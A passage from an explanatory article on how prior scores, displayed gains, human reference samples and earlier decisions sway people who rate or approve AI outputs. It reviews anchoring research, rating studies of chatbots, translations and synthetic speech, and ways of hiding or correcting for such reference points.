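# Hiding prior scores and other reference points from people who review AI outputs

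## What a reviewer sees besides the output, and how it can change the verdict

Companies that build or use AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. Raters score chatbot answers and machine translations, checkers look for mistakes in AI-written reports, and reviewers decide whether an output may go to a customer. These people often see more than the output, such as a score from an earlier round, the previous version, an answer written by a human, or a figure for the AI system's confidence. Examiners, managers, journal editors and forensic laboratories have long dealt with such information, and some of them hide it. It is unclear whether hiding it makes verdicts on AI outputs more accurate, and whether it stops people from approving work they should reject.

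Suppose a company's AI system answers customers' questions about refunds. One answer scored badly, so the system rewrote it, and a reviewer must now approve or reject the new version. Company policy is to approve any answer worth at least 65 points out of 100. The top of the screen shows the previous version's score of 40 and a gain of +20, which is based on an automatic grader's score of 60 for the new version. The reviewer may start to form an opinion from these figures before reading the answer.

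A reference point is anything the reviewer can compare the answer with, such as an earlier score, a previous version or a model answer. The 40 is a prior score, meaning a score given earlier to the same work or to an earlier version of it. The +20 is the gap, the displayed difference between the current output's score and that of a previous output. The 65 is the approval threshold, the lowest score at which the firm accepts an output. A false approval is the acceptance of an output that the reviewer should have rejected. An anchor is a value that a person sees before judging and that pulls their judgement towards it. A reference point may instead have no effect, or it may push the judgement away, as when a very bad first version makes a mediocre second one look good. Experiments usually compare a shown condition, in which reviewers see the reference point, with a hidden condition, in which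 they do not.

### How a visible number gets into the verdict

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes the classic demonstration, which did not involve reviewing. People estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to pick a number between 0 and 100. Each person said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

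Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, adjust, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. High school students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while others who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few figures and then adjusted upwards by too little. On this account, a reviewer who starts at a displayed score of 80 and takes off points for each flaw would stop while the score was still too high.

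A number from a wheel is an extreme case, and later experiments suggest that its pull is relatively weak. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average pull of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for unpublished null results. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random. This offers little reassurance to the firm with the refund answers, because a prior score is not random. It is on the same scale as the verdict and concerns nearly the same text. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 participants, also found that less informative numbers pulled less, while extreme numbers and a heavy mental load increased the pull. Putting a page break between the number and the estimate made little or no difference, so moving the old score to the previous screen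 of a review tool does not amount to hiding it.

Another explanation is that an anchor affects what the reviewer notices. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that an anchor brings to mind the features of an object that fit it and makes the others harder to think of. Someone pricing a bus trip thinks of diesel fumes and hard plastic seats when they see a low figure, and of a tour bus with reclining seats and a bar when they see a high one. In their experiments, prompting people to think of ways in which the item differed from the anchor reduced the anchor's effect. Prompting them to think of similarities made no difference, presumably because they were already doing so.

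A reference point can sway people's judgment even when they can examine the thing they are judging. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and then estimate its value. The listing price swayed both groups. By analogy, a reviewer who sees a prior score of 80 above an AI answer may notice its clear structure and polite tone, while one who sees 40 may look for errors such as a wrong date.

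Psychologists disagree about which of these accounts is right, or whether either is. Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997) gave the idea of a search for fitting evidence its standard form, called selective accessibility. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings. If people instead stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave their answers closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In the first study, however, people under a time limit answered faster but did not report feeling more hurried, so the limit may have put less pressure on them than intended. The metastudy's results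 still fit adjustment better than selective accessibility, and Harris and Speekenbrink (2023), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, allow that several processes may produce anchoring.

This disagreement has little bearing on whether to hide a score, because a number the reviewer never sees cannot affect the verdict in any of these ways. It matters a good deal for easier remedies that leave the score visible. Giving reviewers more time makes sense if they stop adjusting too early, and asking them to list reasons why the old score might be wrong makes sense if they overlook such reasons.

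A gap works differently, because it leads the reviewer to ask whether the answer got better instead of whether it is good enough. Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, separate the level of an outcome from its displacement, the distance and direction from some reference level, and report that satisfaction rises with both. A questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, reports that change weighs more heavily when the framing draws attention to it, as "+20" does. Both works are about satisfaction with outcomes that people want for themselves, so their findings may not apply to quality control.

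Research on the word "revised" is closer to the reviewer's situation. *The revision bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) reports nine studies of how people judge things that have been changed. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *department of duh*, MBA students in the first study thought better of their revised résumés the more these differed from the originals. Outside observers' ratings did not confirm this. The observers preferred originals falsely labelled as revisions to revisions falsely labelled as originals. So the label alone can make work seem better, even before any gap appears on the screen.

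A reviewer may also defer to a prior score. It may have come from a senior colleague or a grading system the firm has paid for, and the reviewer may not want to contradict it. Even when the source isn't named, people may assume that nobody would show them a useless number. Chapman and Johnson raise this possibility but then report anchoring with completely random numbers, so deference cannot fully explain anchoring. It could still explain much of the effect of a real prior score, and it could be justified. If a colleague spent an hour checking the answer and gave it 80, a reviewer who has spent two minutes on it should move towards 80, though it is hard to say how far.

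### How much weight a prior score deserves

A simple model gives an answer. Write the reviewer's verdict as a blend of two numbers:

final score = (1 − w) × own reading + w × prior score

Here w is the weight on the prior score, a share between 0 and 1. Suppose that both numbers estimate the quality of the same output, that neither runs systematically high or low, and that their errors are independent. The reviewer's error has standard deviation s and the prior score's error has standard deviation t. The variance of the blend's error is then (1 − w)²s² + w²t². Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

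best w = s² / (s² + t²)

A noisy reviewer should lean on the prior score, and a precise reviewer facing a noisy prior score should mostly ignore it.

For example, the same reviewer gets a different answer with a prior score of 80 from a quick automatic check. From reading the answer alone, the reviewer would give it 60. The reviewer's typical error is 10 points and the check's is 20, so s = 10, t = 20, and the best weight for the prior score is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. The blend is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64, one point under the threshold of 65, so the reviewer should reject the answer. A reviewer who weights the two scores equally gets 70 and approves it. The verdict flips at a weight of 0.25, so even slightly overweighting the prior score can change it.

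The approval may still be correct, because the 64 is an estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve and the firm knows nothing else about the answer, there is about a 46 per cent chance that its true quality is 65 or better. The harm from overweighting the prior score appears over many verdicts. A reviewer who ignores the score has a typical error of 10 points. The error falls to about 8.9 with the optimal weight of 0.2, returns to 10 at 0.4, and reaches about 11.2 at 0.5. For any s and t, showing the prior score increases the average squared error only when reviewers give it more than twice the optimal weight.

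This standard is more forgiving than the wheel experiment suggests, and in some settings it favors showing the prior score. If the two errors are swapped, so that the reviewer is off by 20 points and the prior score by 10, the best weight on the prior score becomes 0.8. Hiding the score then leaves the reviewer with an error of 20 points instead of 8.9. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) is otherwise about the harm from anchoring, but it also acknowledges that earlier scores can help raters calibrate when individual human ratings are noisy.

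Reviewers may not find the right weight unaided, judging by another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples. Some people read a description of a student teacher's practice lesson and rated the lesson, while others read the same description and predicted the teacher's standing five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although a single lesson is weak evidence about a career. The people predicting relied on what the description suggested and did not make the allowance for reliability that w represents.

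The best weight on the prior score also depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose the automatic check and the reviewer both overrate fluent prose, so their errors tend to go the same way. With s = 10, t = 20 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight drops from 0.2 to zero. Tversky and Kahneman note that predictions from several sources are more accurate when the sources are independent, yet people feel more confident when the sources overlap, because overlapping sources agree.

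When the prior score belongs to an older version, its error as a measure of the new version includes any change in quality from the rewrite, which makes t larger and the best weight smaller. If rewrites usually help, the old score is also too low on average, and the firm would have to correct for that before blending the scores.

The firm can use the prior score without showing it to the reviewer. It can hide the 80, collect the reviewer's 60, and let the software apply the weight of 0.2. This gives the same 64 without relying on anyone's self-restraint. But if the reviewer sees the 80 and sensibly reports 64, the software then counts the 80 a second time, giving 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 80 = 67.2, and the answer goes out. The software needs a score that doesn't already include the prior score. This is one reason to collect the reviewer's score before revealing the prior one, even if the firm then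 lets the reviewer revise (a procedure known as delayed reveal).

To set the weight, the firm needs estimates of s and t, which have to come from outputs whose quality it has established by a slower and better method. Arithmetic also can't blend everything a previous reviewer might pass on. A note that the refund period is wrong contains more information than any score, and hiding the note loses that information.

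### Gains, low scores and the direction of the push

The reviewer sees the refund answer with its last score of 40 and its gain of 20, and judges it to be worth 60, so it should fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer adds three tenths of the displayed gap as credit for progress. The score becomes 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 66, and the answer is approved. The next answer is also worth 60 but has dropped from 70, so the same adjustment lowers its score to 57. Both answers fall equally short of the standard, but the refund answer reaches a customer because its earlier draft scored lower.

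Displayed gains also tend to be larger than the real improvement. Tversky and Kahneman point out that children who do worst on one version of an aptitude test do somewhat better, on average, on an equivalent version, even with no teaching in between. Part of any very low score is bad luck, which does not usually repeat. AI answers that a firm sends back because they scored badly are selected in the same way. If the first version deserved 50 and an unlucky reading put it at 40, then 10 points of a displayed 20-point gain come from measurement error.

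On its own, the old score of 40 would lower the verdict, whereas the gain raises it, even though both describe the same history. If the 40 acts as an anchor with a weight of 0.2, the reviewer's 60 becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger for a given screen and group of reviewers.

Hiding a prior score can make reviewers either stricter or more lenient. Suppose a reviewer would give a revised answer 68 on its own, but sees its prior score of 40 and gives that score a weight of 0.2. The final score is 62.4, and the answer fails. If the 40 is hidden, the answer gets 68 and passes. Hiding the score prevents a wrongful rejection if the revision fixed the fault that led to the 40, but it causes a false approval if the fault is still there and the reviewer missed it.

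Most prior scores may well be low. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that when outputs are resubmitted until they pass, accepted outputs never come back, so every prior score attached to a resubmission is below the passing threshold. If those scores act as anchors, hiding them should lead to more approvals, some of which may be mistakes.

Hiding also works only on reference points that appear on the screen. Reviewers have others in their heads, and these change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and can also vote that both are bad. They used only models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3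 per cent, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

Their model of a vote explains how both can be true. A voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a personal threshold, but picks a winner by comparing the two. If the threshold rises as people get used to better AI, or if they grow more alert to flaws, absolute verdicts become harsher while comparisons can stay the same. An approval is an absolute verdict, so it can drift even when every prior score is hidden. A firm that compares this year's approvals with last year's could mistake that drift for an effect of newly hiding the scores.

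### Influence, agreement and accuracy

An experiment on hidden scores can measure influence, agreement or accuracy, and reports are easy to misread because "less bias" can mean a change in any of the three. Influence is how far the reference point moves the verdicts. Researchers measure it by comparing verdicts given with and without the reference point, as in studies where examiners re-mark scripts with the first marks removed, or by showing some people a high number and others a low one. Agreement is how close reviewers' verdicts are to one another, and accuracy is how close they are to the right answer. When reviewers approve or reject outputs, measuring accuracy means counting false approvals and wrongful rejections.

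Suppose an answer deserves a score of 60, the threshold for approval is 65, and three reviewers score it without seeing a prior score. They give it 52, 60 and 68, so one of them wrongly approves it. If all three had seen a prior score of 80 and given it a weight of 0.5, their scores would have been 66, 70 and 74. The spread would have halved from 16 points to 8, making the reviewers look more consistent, but all three would have wrongly approved the answer. With a prior score of 60 and the same weight, their scores would have been 56, 60 and 64. The spread would again have been 8 points, but all three would have correctly rejected the answer. Because the reviewers rely on the prior score and agree with one another to the same degree in both cases, only someone who knows that the answer deserves 60 can tell which prior score misled them.

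In laboratory studies of anchoring, as Chapman and Johnson explain, experimenters tell participants that the number is uninformative, so any influence it has counts as bias. Real prior scores usually contain some information, so their influence isn't necessarily bias. If they influence reviewers less after a firm hides them, that could mean reviewers have stopped copying bad scores or that they have lost useful information.

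Measuring accuracy therefore requires outputs with known right answers, such as answers to questions with a checkable solution, texts in which the researchers have planted errors, or cases that later events settled. An expert panel's judgments can substitute for known answers if the panel did not see the reference point. If the panel saw the same prior score as the reviewers, comparing the reviewers with the panel measures agreement rather than accuracy. The test set also needs both good and bad outputs. A change that merely lowers every score will reduce false approvals, but it will also cause wrongful rejections, which show up only among outputs that deserved to pass.

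## Chatbot raters shown an example score

Around 2020, researchers often paid online workers to rate chatbots' replies, and the ratings tended to be inconsistent. Novikova and colleagues had found that ratings were more consistent when workers saw a human reply with a score of 100 and scored the chatbot's reply by comparison. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked whether the workers agreed more only because seeing the 100 shifted all their scores in the same direction.

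The researchers recruited 77 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each worker rated 50 sets of replies to Reddit conversations for readability (whether the reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fit the conversation). Three chatbot models that the researchers had trained wrote the replies. Workers could give any number as a score, a method called magnitude estimation. Only two of the groups also saw the reply that a person had posted, with a score of 100 on both measures. The researchers also varied whether workers rated both qualities on one screen or on separate screens.

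| Group | Workers | Mean rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, no example | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen, example scored 100 | 22 | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens, no example | 18 | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Separate screens, example scored 100 | 19 | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The example raised the mean rating by 14 points on one screen and by about 8 on separate screens. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, rose in three of the four comparisons and fell slightly in the fourth. This correlation is near 1 when the ratings differ mainly because the replies differ, and near 0 when they differ mainly for other reasons, such as who is rating.

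The 14-point difference depends on very few people. Among workers on one screen who finished faster than average, the mean score was 73.53 with the example and 71.19 without it. Among slower workers, the means were 72.35 and 39.65, but only seven of them had no example. (One of the paper's tables gives eleven, but only seven fits the no-example group's overall mean of 58.92.) The example score of 100 may have strongly affected people who took their time, or a few severe raters may have landed in the same group by chance.

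The gain in agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody had established what scores the replies deserved. With magnitude estimation, it isn't even clear what a correct score would be. One worker's 40 and another's 70 can express the same opinion, and an example scored at 100 gives them a common unit. Some of the extra agreement may therefore be harmless, but a bad example could increase agreement just as much. Suppose someone on Reddit asks which laptop to buy and the human reply is a joke. Workers who see the joke scored at 100 for coherence may all give low scores to a chatbot that offers sensible advice.

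In the same experiment, among workers who rated on one screen without the example, agreement on readability was 0.75 for the faster workers and 0.23 for the slower ones. Few people would take the higher agreement as evidence that hurried ratings are better.

Santhanam and colleagues called their study exploratory and acknowledged that they could not tell whether the human reply or the number had caused the effect. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its chatbots belonged to a generation known for dull, generic replies. Later work on stories suggests that a human example can help. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) found that online workers, unlike English teachers, failed to distinguish a model's stories from human ones, even after strict screening. The workers' judgments improved when they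 saw the model's text alongside human text. Distinguishing the two is closer to a test of accuracy than agreement among raters is, but it assumes that the human text is better, which becomes less safe as models improve. Perhaps a human text helps raters calibrate while a number attached to it misleads them.

### The rater's own previous decisions

A reviewer who has just rejected ten refund answers still remembers them when the eleventh arrives, even if the firm has removed the example from the screen. Managers who rely on last year's ratings of their staff are also using their own earlier judgments as a reference point.

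Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a rater's score depends on the score they gave just before. They fitted this equation:

current score = a + b × previous score + c × true quality + noise

If raters judge each item on its own, b is zero. In one dataset, workers rated Spanish-to-English machine translations on a 100-point slider, and the average score from at least 15 reliable workers stood in for true quality. For reliable workers, b was 0.03, so when the previous score was 20 points higher, the next score was about 0.6 of a point higher. For workers whose ratings failed the quality checks, b was 0.19. Among reliable workers, b shrank with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last.

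These effects are small, but using more raters did not remove them, because everyone saw the translations in the same order. Translations that followed a good one scored higher than those that followed a bad one, by 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's ratings and 0.12 with the average of fifteen workers. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the errors cancel in the average. This helps less when a single reviewer decides whether an answer goes out, because there are no other ratings to average.

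Mathur and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two tasks with only two possible answers. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events came first, and they were less likely to give an answer if they had just given it. They may have felt that a run of identical answers had gone on too long, or each item may have looked different by contrast with the last. Approving or rejecting an output is also a choice between two answers, so a reviewer's scores could drift towards the previous score while a run of approvals makes the next approval less likely.

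Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for carry-over where more was at stake. They analysed 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who screened applicants to a graduate programme at a large American university. They also collected 3,570 decisions from 90 online workers, who read product reviews and said whether each product interested them. In both settings, the longer a run of rejections had lasted, the less likely the next item was to get a "yes". The correlation between each decision and the number of decisions since the last "yes" was −0.25 for admissions and −0.22 for products.

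That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. A strict academic, or one with many weak applicants, will have long runs of rejections and will probably reject the next applicant too, even if no decision influences another. The academics could also read the files in any order, so weak applicants may have ended up next to each other.

Echterhoff and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which corrects decisions after they are made. They trained an algorithm to predict the right decision without knowing the order of the items, and used the length of each run to estimate how likely the reviewer was to be anchored. Where anchoring seemed likely, the algorithm's prediction could replace the reviewer's decision. Agreement with the admissions committee's final decisions rose by about 2 per cent, and agreement with the star ratings in the product reviews rose by about 5 per cent. In admissions,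 however, the correlation with earlier decisions barely changed, from −0.25 to −0.24. The algorithm was also trained on the committee's own decisions and predicted them with 98 per cent accuracy, so using its predictions would probably have raised agreement whether or not reviewers were anchored.

The correction also does little for a firm worried about false approvals. The published formula can turn a rejection into an admission but never the reverse, and accuracy on applicants whom the committee rejected stayed at 84 per cent. In the product data, accuracy on badly reviewed items rose from 81 to 87 per cent, but the published formula could not have produced that gain, so the researchers may have used a different rule there.

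The other remedy changes the order in which people see the items. A model of the reviewer's recent decisions picks the next item to keep anchoring low. Echterhoff and colleagues tested this only on products, because they considered a live experiment on admissions unethical. Agreement with the star ratings rose by about 7 per cent compared with a random order, while alternating strong and weak items raised it by 3 per cent. Workers said "yes" to 11 per cent of the badly reviewed products instead of 19 per cent, the study's closest evidence of a fall in false approvals. But the star ratings came from the people who wrote the reviews, and a worker can reasonably have no interest in a book that someone else loved.

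To alternate strong and weak answers, a firm needs to know roughly which are which before anyone reviews them. For the refund answers, it could use the automatic grader's score and hide that score from the reviewer.

An easier option is to choose only the first few items each person rates. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports 17 experimental treatments with 1,640 people, who scored how positive customer reviews were from 1 to 5. People who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who started with very negative ones gave higher scores. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of the drift in the translation ratings.

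Toker and colleagues then tried opening with three chosen practice reviews, first a moderate one, then a very negative one, then one in the middle of the scale. The mean error on the remaining reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.47 of a point, excluding the unavoidable error from using whole-number scores. Three randomly chosen practice reviews reduced it only to 0.54. The researchers used averages from more than a hundred people as the correct scores. Each person had seen the reviews in a random order, so most order effects should have cancelled out. Since raters will compare each item with something, a firm may do better to choose the first comparisons carefully than to leave them to chance.

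The order of items can affect ratings even when raters aren't comparing them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 people who each received a batch of 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. If reviewers of AI outputs also flag fewer faults as they tire, they will approve more outputs late in a shift, even if prior scores and other reference points are hidden.

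### Standards that rise over months

Carry-over from one item to the next lasts minutes, but a reviewer's idea of an acceptable answer can also shift over months, as in the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied. They measured the rise in "both are bad" votes by comparing votes only within the same pair of unchanged models:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = usual level for that pair + β × months since May 2023 + adjustment for the prompt

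The first term accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only changes over time. β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18) before any adjustment for prompts. That is a steep rise, since "both are bad" averaged 17.1 per cent of these votes.

Three explanations other than harsher voters do not seem to account for the whole rise. One is that people asked harder questions, but adjusting for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length only reduced the estimate to 1.57 points. Another is that companies quietly changed how they ran supposedly fixed models. This is probably not the full cause, because the trend was still 2.12 points for pairs of models with published, fixed weights, and 1.16 points for pairs whose answers stayed about the same length. Changes to the website did not explain the rise either, since the share of rejections also rose between those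 changes.

New voters were harsher than old ones, which explains part of the rise in rejections, but individual voters also became harsher over time. The same voter's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 points when the voter judged the same pair of models at least a month apart. Newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. They must have brought at least part of that standard from elsewhere, and Arena could not have prevented that part by hiding anything on its own site.

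The estimate has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. They couldn't read the prompts, which may have become harder in ways their categories missed. The average model on Arena improved at a nearly steady rate, so they can't show that better AI, rather than something else that changed over time, caused the change. The votes end in August 2024, so we can't tell from them whether standards have kept rising at that pace.

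Chen and colleagues found no sign that voters became harsher right after seeing a strong model, which seems to conflict with the contrast effect that Toker and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues knew only how strong the previous models were in general, and a strong model can still give a poor answer to a particular question.

A firm can at least measure this drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracted it from each model's results, the average trend across 18 models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The firm with the refund answers could try something similar by slipping the same few saved answers into the queue every month. If reviewers approved 80 per cent of them in January and 70 per cent in June, they would have become stricter. The firm might not want to correct for all of that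 change, since its customers may have come to expect better answers too.

### The missing trial

No published experiment appears to have hidden a prior score, or the gap between two versions, from people deciding whether to approve revised AI outputs. Santhanam and colleagues showed or hid a score, but it belonged to a different text, and the raters didn't have to approve anything. Kapetanovic and colleagues attached made-up earlier scores to supposedly revised answers, but their judges were AI models.

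*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a fairly similar study with human reviewers, examines how people check and correct AI-suggested labels. People who saw three errors at the start made only slightly more unnecessary corrections afterwards, and the difference may have been due to chance. So a poor first impression of the AI did not seem to last. Reviewers had a weak tendency to underreport errors, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. But the reference point was the AI's current suggestion, not a prior score.

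A direct trial would need at least three groups of reviewers judging the same revised answers. The first would see only the answer, the second would also be told that it was a revision, and the third would see the old score and the gain as well. Without the second group, researchers could not separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of being told the answer was revised. Some of the answers would also have to be much improved but still not good enough.

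## Speech and translation raters with the human reference hidden

The chatbot raters saw a human reply and a score of 100 together, so nobody could tell which of the two had changed their ratings. People who rate synthetic speech and machine translation also judge the output against a human reference, which is a recording or translation made by a person, but it usually comes without a score. Speech researchers have tried hiding which recording is the human one, and translation researchers have tried giving raters different human translations or only the text in its original language.

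### How the MUSHRA listening test works

Many speech researchers use a listening test called MUSHRA, which engineers developed to compare ways of compressing sound, for example for internet radio. The test's rules are in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology.

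Each page of the test starts with a short recording labelled as the reference, followed by several unlabelled samples. Some come from the systems under test, one is an exact copy of the reference, and at least two are copies that the researchers have muffled by removing the higher frequencies. (The standard calls these muffled copies anchors, but they are not anchors in the psychological sense.) The listener can switch freely between all the recordings and scores each unlabelled sample from 0 to 100. Each 20-point band of the scale has a name, from "bad" at the bottom to "excellent" at the top.

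Afterwards the researchers drop any listener who scored the unlabelled copy of the reference below 90 on more than 15 per cent of the pages, because a careful listener should notice that it is identical to the reference. They also drop any listener who scored the less muffled of the two degraded samples above 90 on more than 15 per cent of the pages.

These rules make sense for compression. The reference is the original recording that each system compressed, so every audible difference from it is a fault. But a speech system may pause in a different place or stress a different word than the human speaker and still sound as good or better. ITU intended the test for systems with obvious flaws and warns that the results may be invalid if most scores are above 80. The rule for dropping listeners also becomes a problem when the speech system is very good. Someone who prefers the machine's voice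 may give the human recording 80, and the researchers would then discard that person's scores as unreliable.

### Taking the label off the human recording

*Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) compared the ordinary test with a version that had no labelled reference and included the human recording only as one of the unlabelled samples. Listeners rated three speech systems in Hindi or Tamil, on 100 sentences each. Across four versions of the test, 492 listeners gave 246,000 ratings; 213 of them took the ordinary version and 199 took the version without the label.

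| Language and version | Human recording | Best system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil, labelled reference | 85.22 | 71.38 | 13.84 |
| Tamil, no label | 78.69 | 76.64 | 2.05 |
| Hindi, labelled reference | 84.18 | 67.65 | 16.53 |
| Hindi, no label | 76.39 | 68.75 | 7.64 |

Without the label, the gap between the human recording and the best system was 11.79 points smaller in Tamil and 8.89 points smaller in Hindi. The human recording's score fell by 6.53 points in Tamil and 7.79 in Hindi, which accounts for just over half of the change in Tamil and most of it in Hindi. The rest came from the best system's score, which rose by 5.26 points in Tamil and 1.10 in Hindi.

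The three systems finished in the same order with and without the label, so a firm choosing between them would have made the same choice either way. But a firm that approved any voice with an average score of at least 75 would have rejected the best Tamil system in the ordinary test and approved it in the other.

Varadhan and colleagues also ran a blind paired test, which helps show which verdict was closer to the truth. In each language, 15 listeners heard a human and a machine version of the same sentence without knowing which was which, and compared them on a scale from −3 to +3. The best Tamil system scored +0.24, a slight preference for the machine, with listeners preferring it in 54 per cent of comparisons and the human recording in 41 per cent. Naturalness depends on how a voice sounds to listeners, so a blind preference is about as close to a right answer as anyone can get. By that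 standard, the 14-point deficit in the ordinary Tamil test was badly misleading, and rejecting the system for it would have been a mistake.

In Hindi, removing the label seems to have solved only part of the problem. The best system scored −0.10 in the paired test, close to a tie, yet it trailed the human recording by 7.64 points without the label. The weakest system scored −0.66 in the paired test and trailed by 14.40 points. If the two scales were proportional, a score of −0.10 would correspond to a gap of about 2 points.

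Different people took each version, so some of the change may come from the listeners rather than the label. In the same paper, Varadhan and colleagues repeated the ordinary Hindi test with two more samples on each page, one of them from a stronger speech system. The human recording averaged 76.39, the same as it had without the label. Their description implies that the label was still there. If so, the new listeners or the added samples lowered the human recording's score as much as removing the label appeared to.

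Varadhan and colleagues think that listeners reward samples for resembling the reference. They cite the ordinary Hindi test, in which a muffled copy of the human recording scored 70.81, higher than any of the three systems. But removing the label barely changed the muffled copy's lead over the best system, which was 3.2 points with the label and 3.1 without it. Listeners may have liked the human speaker's intonation, even through the muffling. A survey of 89 listeners supports the resemblance explanation more directly. Asked to compare two samples, 55 per cent chose the one they considered closer to the reference and gave that as their reason. They were following the test's instructions, which had told them to use the reference to understand what high quality sounds like.

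The rule for dropping listeners would have widened the gap further. The averages above include everyone, but Varadhan and colleagues also tried removing people who scored the human recording below various cut-offs. Stricter cut-offs raised the human recording's average and lowered the systems' averages. The rule keeps the listeners who most favour the human recording, which makes it more likely that the human recording will be rated best.

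### What listeners lose without a labelled standard

Without a labelled reference, listeners have to decide what a good recording sounds like, and their standards may differ. Biswas (2024), in *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, asked a mailing list of hearing researchers whether anyone had measured the effect. Nobody who replied knew of a direct comparison. One respondent, Hannes Helmholz, had run a test without a reference and found the usual trends, but the ratings were less consistent than in earlier tests with one. He pointed to ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019), a separate standard for tests without a reference, which he said recommends using expert listeners so that ratings stay consistent.

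Varadhan and colleagues found little loss of consistency when they removed the label. The standard deviation of scores changed by less than one point for each system, and rose by 2.6 points in Hindi and 1.3 in Tamil for the human recording. Scores may have stayed consistent because the human recording was still on the page for comparison. Reviewers who judge one AI answer at a time, with nothing to compare it with, could lose more consistency.

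One way to replace the standard is to spell it out. Varadhan and colleagues gave some listeners a scoring sheet on which they counted faults and rated three qualities from 0 to 100. A formula then produced the score:

score = (liveliness + voice quality + rhythm) / 3 − penalties for faults

A mild mispronunciation lowered the score by 5 points, a severe one by 10 and a skipped word by 25. Listeners could change their entries if the result seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3 per cent of cases.

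With the sheet, removing the label reduced the Hindi gap from 15.25 points to 2.95, this time mainly because the best system's score rose by about 10 points. In Tamil the gap was only 5.79 points with the label and 4.89 without it. The label's much larger effect in Hindi is hard to explain, and chance may have played a part, since each version had only 20 listeners per language. The degraded samples also differed. Hindi listeners heard a muffled human voice, while Tamil listeners heard machine speech that the researchers had slowed down and filled with mistakes.

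The sheet reduced the spread of scores by about half compared with the ordinary test, but part of this may come from its guidelines. They suggest marks of 60 to 70 for the most robotic voices, so a robotic voice that made no mistakes would still score about 65, which squeezes the scores into the upper part of the scale. Listeners using the sheet also needed nearly twice as long.

A smaller English test, with 30 listeners, added the sheet and removed the label at the same time. The gap between the human recording and the best system fell from 9.35 points in the ordinary test to 1.10. In the paired test, listeners slightly preferred the machine, at +0.21. The direction is the same as in Hindi and Tamil, but the English test cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the sheet.

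### Translation raters given different references

Any native speaker can judge a recording, but many people who rate translations can't read the original. So organisers of translation tests have often shown them a human translation and asked how much of its meaning the machine translation expresses. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) tested whether the scores depend on which human translation the raters see.

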